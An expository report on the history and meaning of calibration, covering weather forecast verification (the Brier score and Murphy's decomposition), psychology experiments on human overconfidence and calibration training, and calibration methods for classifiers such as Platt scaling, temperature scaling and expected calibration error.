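# The meaning and history of "calibration" in weather forecasting, psychology, machine learning and rationalism

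## Weather forecasts and the basic definitions

In the study of forecasts, calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance, and likewise for the other probabilities she states. Meteorologists developed most of the vocabulary in the first three quarters of the twentieth century. Psychologists then adopted the word in experiments on human confidence, machine learning researchers applied it to the outputs of neural networks, and members of the rationalist community, a largely online movement devoted to better reasoning, used it for a skill that they practise.

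The word "calibration" applies only to a set of forecasts, never to a single one. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) explain in *Calibration of Probabilities* that someone who gives a proposition a probability of .7 has made no demonstrable mistake if it turns out false, but someone who gives .7 to 10,000 independent propositions, of which only 25 are true, has clearly made a mistake. They list several older names for calibration, including "realism", "external validity" and "secondary validity". Meteorologists mostly say "reliability", and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, still treat "calibration" and "reliability" as synonyms. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, find "a perplexing variety of names" for the versions that apply when a forecast covers several classes. For a yes-or-no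 event such as rain, many of these versions reduce to the simple definition above.

Some other uses of the word have little to do with this one. An engineer calibrates a thermometer by adjusting it until its readings match a known standard. A modeller calibrates a simulation by choosing parameter values that make its output fit the data. In writing on automation, a person's trust in a system is calibrated when they rely on it about as much as its track record warrants.

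### From Cooke to the Weather Bureau

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that forecasters give every weather prediction a number showing how much weight they attached to it. Cooke graded 1,951 predictions, and Lichtenstein and colleagues report how often they came true. Predictions with a weight of 5 ("almost certain to be verified") came true 98.5% of the time, those with a weight of 4 ("normal probability") 93.8%, and those with a weight of 3 ("doubtful") 78.7%. For decades meteorologists thought this was the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, until Murphy reported in *The early history of probability forecasts* (1998) that at least some of the reasoning was older.

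Cooke's grades ranked the predictions correctly by likelihood, but Cooke's calibration can't be assessed because the grades had no percentages attached. A reader who took "doubtful" to mean even odds would have been almost thirty percentage points off.

A bad method of scoring percentage forecasts changes the forecasts themselves. Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters could end up "hedging" or "playing the system", stating whatever would score well instead of what they expected. He proposed a score based on squared errors. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores .09 if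 it rains and .49 if it stays dry. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern score. In his example, rain falls on 3 days out of 10, and a forecaster who says 30% every day scores .42, or .21 in the modern form.

Squaring is what takes away the reason to hedge. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 30% and considers announcing some other number x. Her expected score is

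$$0.3(1-x)^2 + 0.7x^2 = 0.21 + (x-0.3)^2,$$

which is lowest when x is .3. Any departure from what she believes costs her its own square. Had the Weather Bureau used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead, her expected score would have been .3 + .4x, and she would have done best to announce 0%. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what he or she believes. The Brier score is one. Another is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, and which is therefore infinite for anyone who declares an event impossible and then sees it occur.

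Brier also compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies for 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, and he advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. He warned, as later writers have many times, that a good match between probabilities and frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are. Judging that also requires knowing how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories.

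Early tests at the Weather Bureau showed considerable miscalibration, not all of it due to ignorance. In a 1951 study, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave chances of rain that were too high across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect the forecasters were being cautious, since the public minds carrying an unneeded umbrella less than getting soaked. Another study, of a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, shows that measured calibration can depend on how the event is defined. The forecasters had not made clear whether a "trace" of rain, less than a hundredth of an inch, counted as rain. The six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces counted, but too high if they did not. The twelve-hour forecasts were too low if traces counted, and very well calibrated otherwise.

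The U.S. Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Its data from April 1967 to March 1968 became the standard evidence that people can be calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues plot a quarter of the data, more than 16,800 forecasts for each of three lead times. Stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of .03 for the period immediately after the forecast, and by only .05 for the third period. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who did most to develop these measures, attributed this close match to years of practice and to the forecasts being made on the job, whereas some of the earlier data came from experiments.

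An average error of three percentage points is very good calibration, but it does not show that the forecasters could tell a wet day from a dry one. A clerk who looked up how often it rains in each town, and gave that number as the forecast every morning, would do about as well on this measure. For periods further ahead, the forecasters used high probabilities less often, which made their forecasts somewhat more like the clerk's.

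### Taking the score apart

To separate the forecaster from the clerk, sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Let there be N forecasts in all. Group k holds n<sub>k</sub> of them, with stated probability f<sub>k</sub>, and the event happens on a share o<sub>k</sub> of its occasions. The event's overall frequency is o. The formula from Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, written for a yes-or-no event, is then

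$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the weather. It is largest, at .25, when the event happens half the time, and zero when the event always or never happens. Resolution measures how far the event's frequency within each forecast group differs from its overall frequency. Higher resolution is better, so the term is subtracted. The reliability term measures the squared difference between the forecast probability and the event's observed frequency in each group. Despite its name, it is higher when forecasts are less reliable, and zero means perfect calibration.

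The uncertainty term is easy to overlook, and *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives an example of how raw scores can then mislead. Two diagnosticians, seeing different patients, score .13 and .23. The first looks better, but only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. Subtracting the uncertainty from each score leaves .04 for the first and −.0175 for the second, so the second diagnostician showed more skill despite the worse raw score.

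Now take 100 days, 30 of them rainy, and four forecasters. The uncertainty is .3 × .7 = .21 for all of them.

Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day, and it rained on 30% of those days. A is therefore perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

Forecaster B says 90% on each of the 30 rainy days and 10% on each of the 70 dry days. These forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly, but they are miscalibrated, because it rained on 100% of the days given 90% and on none of the days given 10%.

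Forecaster C says 60% on 40 days, of which 24 are rainy, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 are rainy. Like A, C is perfectly calibrated, but C can also tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

Forecaster D tosses a coin each morning and forecasts a 100% chance of rain if it lands heads and 0% if it lands tails. Suppose it lands heads on half of the rainy days and half of the dry days. Then it rains on 30% of the heads days and 30% of the tails days.

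| Forecaster | Brier score | Resolution (Murphy) | Reliability term | Resolution (Sanders) | Sharpness (variance of the forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 30% | .21 | 0 | 0 | .21 | 0 |
| B: 90% if rainy, 10% if dry | .01 | .21 | .01 | 0 | .13 |
| C: 60% or 10% | .15 | .06 | 0 | .15 | .06 |
| D: 100% or 0% by coin toss | .50 | 0 | .29 | .21 | .25 |

The column headed "Resolution (Sanders)" is there because the word has two meanings, and lower is better under one while higher is better under the other. Frederick Sanders, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, split the Brier score into two parts a decade before Murphy's formula. Sanders (1963) described forecasting as two jobs, sorting the days into classes by how likely the event is and labelling each class with a probability. B sorts perfectly but labels badly. Within a group of days given the same forecast,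 the average squared error is the scatter of the outcomes, o<sub>k</sub>(1 − o<sub>k</sub>), plus the squared labelling error, (f<sub>k</sub> − o<sub>k</sub>)². Averaged over all forecasts, the labelling errors make up the reliability term, which is the same as in Murphy's formula. Sanders called the average scatter within the groups "resolution", and a forecaster wants as little of it as possible. Murphy then rewrote this scatter as the total scatter minus the part removed by sorting, and called the removed part "resolution". Sanders's resolution is therefore best at zero and Murphy's is best when it equals the uncertainty, and B achieves both. Yates points out that both express the same skill, but "low resolution" in an old paper can mean good or poor sorting, depending on whose definition it uses. This report uses Murphy's definition from here on.

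The 1963 paper adds to the confusion by matching sorting with "sharpness" and labelling with "validity". Yates traces the names "resolution" and "reliability" to a separate note by Sanders.

### Does a lower Brier score mean better calibration?

Wikipedia's article on the Brier score still states that a lower score means better calibration. B's score of .01 is far below A's .21 and C's .15, yet A and C are perfectly calibrated and B is not. Murphy's formula, which appears later in the same article, shows that a low score can also come from high resolution or low uncertainty.

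The mistake also appears in technical writing. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) counts the Brier score among the calibration metrics and takes lower scores to mean that a model is well calibrated. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) does much the same, although it also notes that the score mixes accuracy with calibration. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists the belief among errors common in clinical research and tests it by simulation. One simulated model overstated every patient's true risk by .1, and another overstated or understated it by .1 at random. Both had a median Brier score of .176, but the first model's average forecast was .095 above the rate at which the event occurred, while the second model's average matched that rate.

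The statement holds in one narrow case, when two forecasters sort the days identically and differ only in their labels. Uncertainty and resolution are then the same for both, so the lower score belongs to the better calibrated forecaster. If B says 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%, the score drops from .01 to zero. Statisticians call this kind of relabelling recalibration. The example also shows that miscalibration can add little to the score. B is ten points out every day, but because the score squares the error, this adds only .01. Assessing calibration requires looking at the reliability term or a plot.

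### Sharpness, discrimination and the separate plots

Sharpness is how far forecasts lie from the middle or average value. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before knowing whether it rains. D is the sharpest of the four forecasters despite knowing nothing about the weather.

For a calibrated forecaster, though, sharpness (measured as variance) equals resolution, because the stated probability in every group equals the observed frequency. C has .06 of each. The Brier score of a calibrated forecaster is therefore the uncertainty minus the sharpness. This is one reason for the aim that Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2007, known to statisticians as the sharpness principle, of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. The principle rules out D and ranks C above A. Taken strictly, it also rules out B because B's stated probabilities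 don't match the observed frequencies, although B's forecasts would be more useful than C's to someone planning a picnic, who could correct the probabilities after a few weeks of watching.

B has discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not, whatever numbers are used. Many writers equate it with resolution, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains resolution as the "discriminative power of the forecasts". The two usually go together, but the standard tools for them differ. Discrimination is usually shown with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which has a point for each possible threshold. Every forecast above the threshold counts as a warning, and the point compares the share of rainy days that got a warning with the share of dry days that did. With a threshold of 50%, B warns on all the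 rainy days and none of the dry ones, C warns on 80% of the rainy days and 23% of the dry ones, and D warns on half of each. Only the ranking of the forecasts matters, so B's curve would stay the same if B said 51% and 49%.

Resolution does not require that events be more likely when their forecast probabilities are higher. Yates imagines an analyst who forecasts the probability of a rise in the Dow Jones average, always giving an even number of tenths (.0, .2, .4 and so on) before a rise and an odd number before a fall. This analyst has perfect resolution, "absurd as it may seem".

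Because a single number cannot show all these qualities, some statisticians now plot them separately. The reliability diagram, or calibration curve, plots observed frequency against stated probability, so perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) put it beside the ROC curve and a third curve for the overall score. For comparing many forecasters, they suggest a simpler chart with one dot for each, with miscalibration on one axis and discrimination on the other. One of their examples is a contest in forecasting solar flares a day ahead. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had the best Brier score, .144, with excellent calibration and the best discrimination. The Belgian observatory's forecasts scored .172 and a set from Trinity College Dublin .193, and both overstated the chance of a flare.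 The Korean agency scored .184 and had the weakest discrimination of the four. Overstated chances can be corrected by relabelling the forecasts, whereas weak discrimination requires a better forecasting method.

A reliability diagram can change with the choice of bins. When forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, hardly any two are alike, so whoever draws the diagram has to group them. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew it for one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, over 92 days in 2016, and got drastically different pictures with nine, ten and eleven equal bins. Any number computed from bins has the same problem, including Murphy's reliability term and the expected calibration error used in machine learning. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead determine the bins from the data. Their method merges neighbouring forecast values wherever the higher forecast has the lower observed frequency,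 until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. This assumes that the true chance of the event never falls as the forecast rises, which seems safe for most forecasters.

Measuring calibration and discrimination separately has since helped explain why some studies find that AI weather models do worse than physics-based ones on extreme weather, while others find that they do better. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the European weather centre's main physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model predicted heat records about one and a half times as often as they happened. The AI models predicted them too rarely; one of them, Aurora, predicted them at 38% of the true rate. The physics-based model does better on a score calculated only from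 days when a record fell, because that score ignores false alarms. When false alarms are counted, the AI models do better at longer lead times. Biegert and colleagues split this second score into its parts and found that discrimination was similar for all the models, though slightly lower for one of the AI models. Most of the difference came from miscalibration, which grew steeply with lead time for the physics-based model.

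"Miscalibration" has a slightly broader meaning here, because these models forecast a single temperature or wind speed rather than a probability. A model is calibrated in this sense if, whenever it forecasts a given value, the average outcome matches that value. Minimising squared error trains AI models to predict that average. The physics-based model instead simulates one possible course of the weather, including extremes, and Biegert and colleagues concede that this kind of calibration may not be desirable for it.

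## Quiz experiments in psychology

Psychologists mostly study calibration with quizzes. People answer general-knowledge questions and say how likely each answer is to be right, so the probabilities describe their own knowledge instead of the weather. The experimenter already knows the answers and can collect a couple of hundred judgements in one session. Critics later argued that the experimenter's choice of questions produces some of the results.

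One of the earliest studies defined calibration without using the word. As Lichtenstein and colleagues recount, Joe Adams flashed 40 words at ten people in 1957, showing each word ten times, in brighter light each time. The participants wrote down what they thought they saw and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Adams told them that about p% of the answers given with confidence p should be correct. They were heavily underconfident, perhaps because they knew that the same word would be shown again.

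Adams and a co-author, P. A. Adams, called the property "realism of confidence" in 1961. Stuart Oskamp called it "appropriateness of confidence" in 1962, Murphy and Robert Winkler "secondary validity" in 1971, and Murphy "reliability" in 1973. Lichtenstein and colleagues grouped these terms under the name "calibration" in 1976. They noted that, of the later authors they reviewed, only Oskamp had cited the Adamses and none had cited Oskamp, which may be why the property got so many names.

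Decision analysts were already using the word. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, drafted in 1969 and printed in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ask "How can assessors be calibrated?" They use the verb much as an engineer would, treating the assessor as an instrument that somebody adjusts. In the 1976 review, calibration is a property that people have or lack, whether or not anyone has adjusted them. These are early uses, but not necessarily the first.

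### Two tasks and two meanings of "too high"

In the half-range task, a person reads "Absinthe is (a) a precious stone; (b) a liqueur", chooses an answer, and gives a probability from 50% to 100% that the choice is right. A probability below 50% would mean the other answer was more likely. In the full-range task, the person reads a single statement, such as "Absinthe is a precious stone", and gives a probability from 0% to 100% that it is true.

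In the half-range task, a stated probability that is too high always means overconfidence, but in the full-range task it may mean underconfidence. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on days when it rains 10% of the time has stated too high a number, but she is underconfident, because she is 80% confident that it will stay dry and is right 90% of the time.

| Stated chance of rain | How often it rains | What the forecaster favours | Verdict |
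|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | dry: 80% confident, right 90% of the time | underconfident |
| 20% | 30% | dry: 80% confident, right 70% of the time | overconfident |
| 80% | 70% | rain: 80% confident, right 70% of the time | overconfident |
| 80% | 90% | rain: 80% confident, right 90% of the time | underconfident |

McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, states the rule behind the table, which is that overconfidence on a full scale means giving probabilities that are too high above 50% and too low below it. Lichtenstein and colleagues use the term less consistently. They define overconfidence as fewer statements turning out true than the assigned probability implies, which would make the first row overconfident. But they also describe a set of rain forecasts from 1962, which were too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top, as overconfident about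 both rain and no rain. A meteorologist and a psychologist looking at the same diagram could easily disagree about whether the forecaster is overconfident.

The half-range task also changes what the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula measures. For rain, the term depends only on the weather, but here the event is "my answer is correct", so it depends on how much the person knows.

### How overconfident people are

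Half-range results usually show considerable overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that people are typically right about 60% of the time when they say 70%, and about 75% of the time when they say 90%. People were wrong on about a fifth of the answers they called absolutely certain, and they were willing to bet money on those answers.

Professional experience didn't eliminate overconfidence in Oskamp's 1962 study. He gave 200 personality-test profiles to 28 psychology undergraduates, 23 trainee clinical psychologists and 21 experienced ones. Half the profiles came from men admitted to a veterans' hospital for psychiatric reasons and half from men admitted for medical reasons, and the judges had to say which. All three groups were overconfident overall. The undergraduates did worst, getting 70% right with an average confidence of 78%. But on the profiles that a statistical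 formula had marked as easy, all three groups were underconfident, with 87% right and an average confidence of 83%.

People make much larger errors when they estimate ranges. Alpert and Raiffa asked students, most of them at Harvard Business School, to give a low value that an unknown quantity had a 1% chance of falling below and a high value that it had a 1% chance of exceeding. The truth should fall outside such a 98% interval 2% of the time, but it did so 46% of the time. When another group gave the minimum and maximum *possible* values, the truth fell outside their ranges 47% of the time. Across the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 98% intervals commonly missed 20% to 50% of the true values.

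Part of this overconfidence comes from how the experimenter asks the question. In a 1975 experiment, some people supplied the ends of each interval, and 34% of the true values fell outside. Others were given values and supplied probabilities, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. Only 5% of the true values fell outside the intervals implied by their answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people asked for a range start from their best guess and move too little away from it. The same theory predicts underconfidence when the experimenter supplies the value, because people then start from 50%. Some data fit this prediction, but one study of country populations found overconfidence with this method too.

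### Hard and easy questions

Oskamp's easy profiles were an early case of the hard-easy effect, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff established in a 1977 paper. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They shift from overconfidence to underconfidence when they get roughly 75% to 80% of answers right. In 16 experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People lowered their confidence when the questions got harder, but not by enough. When they judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a picture, or whether a stock would rise, their confidence had no visible relation to their accuracy.

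Knowing the subject didn't improve people's calibration, except by making the questions easier. Psychology graduate students answered 76% of both psychology and general knowledge questions correctly, and were no better calibrated on the psychology questions.

Some of the effect, perhaps most of it, is statistical. Suppose a person's inner sense of certainty is perfectly calibrated, but the number she writes down is randomly a little too high or too low. Some of the answers she marks 100% are ones she felt only 90% sure of, so not all of them are right. Some of those she marks 50% are ones she felt 60% sure of, so more than half are right. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) used this kind of error to reconcile two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. Some psychologists had averaged judgements at each true probability and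 found people too cautious, while others had averaged outcomes at each stated probability and found them too bold. Random error produces both patterns from the same data. This is regression to the mean, which occurs whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, divide the argument into several effects. One arises because the confidence scale ends at 50% and 100%. Someone who spreads her ratings evenly between those ends, whatever the question, has an average confidence of 75%. She will look overconfident on any quiz where she gets less than 75% right and underconfident on any where she gets more. In real data, the crossover also comes at about 75%. Another effect comes from luck. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share correct, so a lucky score lowers it and an unlucky one raises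 it. If four people each have a true accuracy and a confidence of 75%, and chance gives two of them scores of 80% and two 70%, the data show a perfect hard-easy effect even though none of them is biased.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had already dealt with part of this problem. In the 1977 study, a question counted as hard if many people got it wrong, so a question could be labeled hard because of bad luck. For *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), they fixed the difficulty of 500 questions in advance. Most asked which of two places had more people, and a question was easy if one population was much larger than the other. The 35 people who took the test, some of them trained in calibration or expert in it, got about 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. The effect remained, with untrained people's confidence rising by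 less than four points for every ten-point rise in accuracy from the hard questions to the easy ones. Fixing difficulty in advance rules out luck in sorting the questions but not random error in the numbers people wrote down, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wrote that the effect "can be viewed as a regression effect".

In reply to the regression argument, Harvey (1997) said that its supporters seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. This reply has some merit. Juslin and colleagues accept that when confidence and accuracy are imperfectly related, people really will be consistently too sure on hard quizzes, but they doubt that a bias in thinking is the cause. If people are overconfident because they search memory for reasons in favour of their answer, it would be odd for them to start searching for reasons against it once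 the quiz became easy enough.

Another objection is that quiz writers like questions that catch people out, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia, and good calibration is impossible on such questions. In several studies, researchers drew questions at random from a natural set and found that overconfidence shrank or vanished. Dale Griffin and Tversky answered in 1992 that random questions are easier, so the hard-easy effect would explain the difference. Juslin and colleagues then compared many experiments and found a difference between hand-picked and randomly drawn questions that difficulty could not explain. Once they corrected for the ends of the scale and for luck, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared.

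Their conclusion applies to two-choice general-knowledge questions, not to the intervals. Random errors can raise a 2% miss rate more easily than lower it, but they seem unlikely to raise it to 46%.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, separate three things that psychologists had all called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is thinking you did better than other people when you didn't. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are right, and the standard example is giving intervals that are too narrow. Collins, in *Overconfident about overconfidence*, gives examples of each. Professional golfers believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts when the average is nearer 55%, 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average, and people's 90% ranges for the length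 of the Nile contain the right figure only about half the time.

The half-range quiz doesn't separate the first kind, overestimating one's score, from the third, being too sure of one's answers. Someone who averages 80% confidence over 50 questions has in effect predicted 40 right answers. If she gets 35, the same gap of ten percentage points measures both.

The first two kinds of overconfidence often move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that after a hard task, people overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others. After an easy task, they underestimate their performance but believe they did better than others. Their explanation is that people know their own results imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose everyone expected to score 70 points on a quiz, but it was hard and they all scored 40. A person might guess that she scored 50, because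 she noticed the difficulty, and that the others scored 60, because she didn't see them struggle. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three kinds and the closest to miscalibration.

### Too little theory, too little discrimination

In their own review, Lichtenstein and colleagues complained of "dust-bowl empiricism", experiments that began from "What would happen if we...?" and had no theory to test. Gideon Keren made the same complaint in a 1991 review. By then there were some theories. Koriat and colleagues had people write down reasons for and against both answers, and found that reasons supporting the chosen answer had the most influence on confidence. McKenzie proposed that people weigh the evidence for and against their own answer and neglect the other answer. If "liqueur" and "precious stone" each seem 70% plausible on their own, the right confidence in either is 50%, but a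 person who looks only at "liqueur" says 70%. In McKenzie's simulation, a judge who ignored the alternative completely was 75% confident on average and could expect to be right 63% of the time. When the judge gave the alternative its full weight, average confidence matched expected accuracy.

Yates complained instead that research emphasised calibration "perhaps to the neglect of other, more important dimensions". He considered discrimination, the ability to tell cases with different outcomes apart, central to forecasting skill. A doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy may be well calibrated but shows no discrimination. A later study, *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, supports Yates's worry. Experts in climate science, statistics and investment were less overconfident than other people, but their resolution, a measure of discrimination, was about as low.

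### Can people learn it, and does it carry over?

Training can improve calibration. In the Adamses' 1958 experiment, 14 people judged 156 pairs of words a day for five days, saying whether the words in each pair were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated and rating their confidence. After each session they saw their own calibration curves. By the fifth day 13 had improved, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy had fallen by 48%. Among six others, who saw only a tally of the confidence ratings they had used, the gap grew by 36%.

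Oskamp's undergraduates became better calibrated in two ways. He taught half of them simple rules for reading the profiles, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. He showed the other half their calibration results, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%. Oskamp measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level, which machine learning researchers now call expected calibration error. It fell from .17 to .10 in the first group and from .15 to .11 in the second. A better calibration score therefore doesn't show whether people have learned more about the subject or about their own accuracy.

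*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) tested two kinds of training using questions on art history. Telling people how well calibrated they had been reduced their overconfidence but didn't change their discrimination. Teaching them art history improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident.

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each, and almost all the improvement came right after the first session. Sessions need to be long because a poorly calibrated person can look well calibrated by chance on a small number of questions. In a simulation that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, a person who said 20% when she should have said 35%, and 80% when she should have said 70%, had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on 100 questions.

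Some of these trained people later took the 500-question test, along with eight experts who had read or done research on calibration. The experts had learned that people are overconfident, and all eight were underconfident. Their calibration score was no better than untrained people's. The trained group scored best, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected luck, because the test happened to be about as hard as the training quizzes. When the difficulty changed, the trained group adjusted their confidence no better than untrained people did, while the experts adjusted about twice as well.

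In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) suggested that efforts to train people in calibration may be misplaced. They argue that a person who gets no feedback along the way should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards the events as independent. For example, someone who assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 statements that all depend on a single fact expects either all 100 or none of them to be true, rather than about 70.

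Calibration training is most useful if it carries over to the judgements people make at work, but there is little evidence that it does. In 1961 the Adamses trained eight people on judgements about coloured dots, general statements and weights lifted blindfold. On the fifth day, they were better calibrated on word pairs than eight untrained people. The 1980 training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. In a 1999 experiment, training on general knowledge reduced overconfidence in eyewitness memory but did not improve overall calibration.

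More recent studies are no more encouraging. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, asked 54 students and recent graduates of a petroleum school for 80% intervals. Among those who received feedback on general-knowledge questions, the share of true values that fell inside their intervals rose from 42% to 59%. On petroleum questions, their intervals contained about 50% of the true values, almost the same as the untrained group's. The comparison is weak because the training was a single emailed document and more of the untrained group had already taken a course that covered calibration.

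In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a commercial course of three to four hours on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts' 90% intervals were too narrow before the course and better calibrated afterwards. On true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Those who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident without making them better at judging what they knew. They had been taught to start with extremely wide ranges and narrow them down, which is sensible advice for intervals but doesn't apply to true-or-false questions.

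## Neural networks and language models

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Machine learning researchers judge its probabilities much as psychologists judge a quiz-taker's, by comparing its confidence in its chosen answers with the share that are right. Psychologists can only give an overconfident person feedback, but engineers can correct an overconfident classifier by adding a formula that adjusts its output probabilities. In this field "to calibrate" usually means adding such a formula, so "calibration" can refer to this correction as well as to the match between confidence and accuracy.

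### From scores to probabilities

Many classifiers don't produce probabilities at all. A support vector machine, a popular kind in the 1990s, gives each case a score. The sign of the score decides the class, and its size shows how far the case lies from the boundary between the classes, but a score of 2.3 tells nobody how likely the answer is to be right. Platt (1999) argued that the output should be a "calibrated posterior probability" and converted the score z with an S-shaped curve:

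$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The number a sets how steep the curve is, and b shifts it sideways. The engineer picks the values that give the best logarithmic score on cases with known answers, preferably ones left out of the training. This method, called Platt scaling, leaves the classifier unchanged.

Neural networks at first seemed not to need recalibration. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that some classifiers push their probabilities towards 0 and 1, while neural networks "predict well calibrated probabilities". They also presented this work to the American Meteorological Society, whose members had been checking the calibration of forecasts for decades.

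A neural network produces one score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T, the temperature, before this step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two classes, only the difference d between the scores matters, and the formula becomes 1/(1 + e<sup>−d/T</sup>). Suppose a network scores "cat" 4 points higher than "dog". At a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the probability of "cat" is 98%. A temperature of 2 halves the difference, and the probability falls to 88%. "Cat" is still the more probable class, as it would be at any temperature, so the accuracy stays the same.

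The engineer chooses T as in Platt scaling, by testing it on cases with known answers. If the network gave 98% to every photo in that set and got 88% of them right, the best temperature would be about 2. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the method fails if the network makes no mistakes on the set, because the best temperature is then zero, which raises every probability to 100%. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same single number to yes-or-no forecasts to test whether they were calibrated. Medical researchers still use versions of Cox's test.

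The "temperature" setting in a language model's developer interface controls how varied the text is. It uses the same formula as temperature scaling, but users choose the value by taste and don't check it against outcomes.

The verb "calibrate" also causes confusion, because engineers call a model "uncalibrated" if nobody has applied an extra step such as temperature scaling, however good its probabilities are. In one experiment on sorting Reuters news articles, the "uncalibrated" network's probabilities were off by an average of 0.85 percentage points before temperature scaling and 0.91 after.

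### Expected calibration error

Those averages are values of the expected calibration error, or ECE, the usual measure of calibration in machine learning. To compute it, sort the N predictions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size n<sub>m</sub>:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

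If a model makes 100 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes another 100 with 65% confidence and gets 65 right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Each group holds half of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.075.

The ECE would also be .075 if the first group had 80% confidence and 95% accuracy, so the ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Like a reliability diagram, it also depends on the grouping. Some researchers use 15 equal ranges of confidence, while others use 100 groups of equal size.

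A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, like the forecaster who always says 30%.

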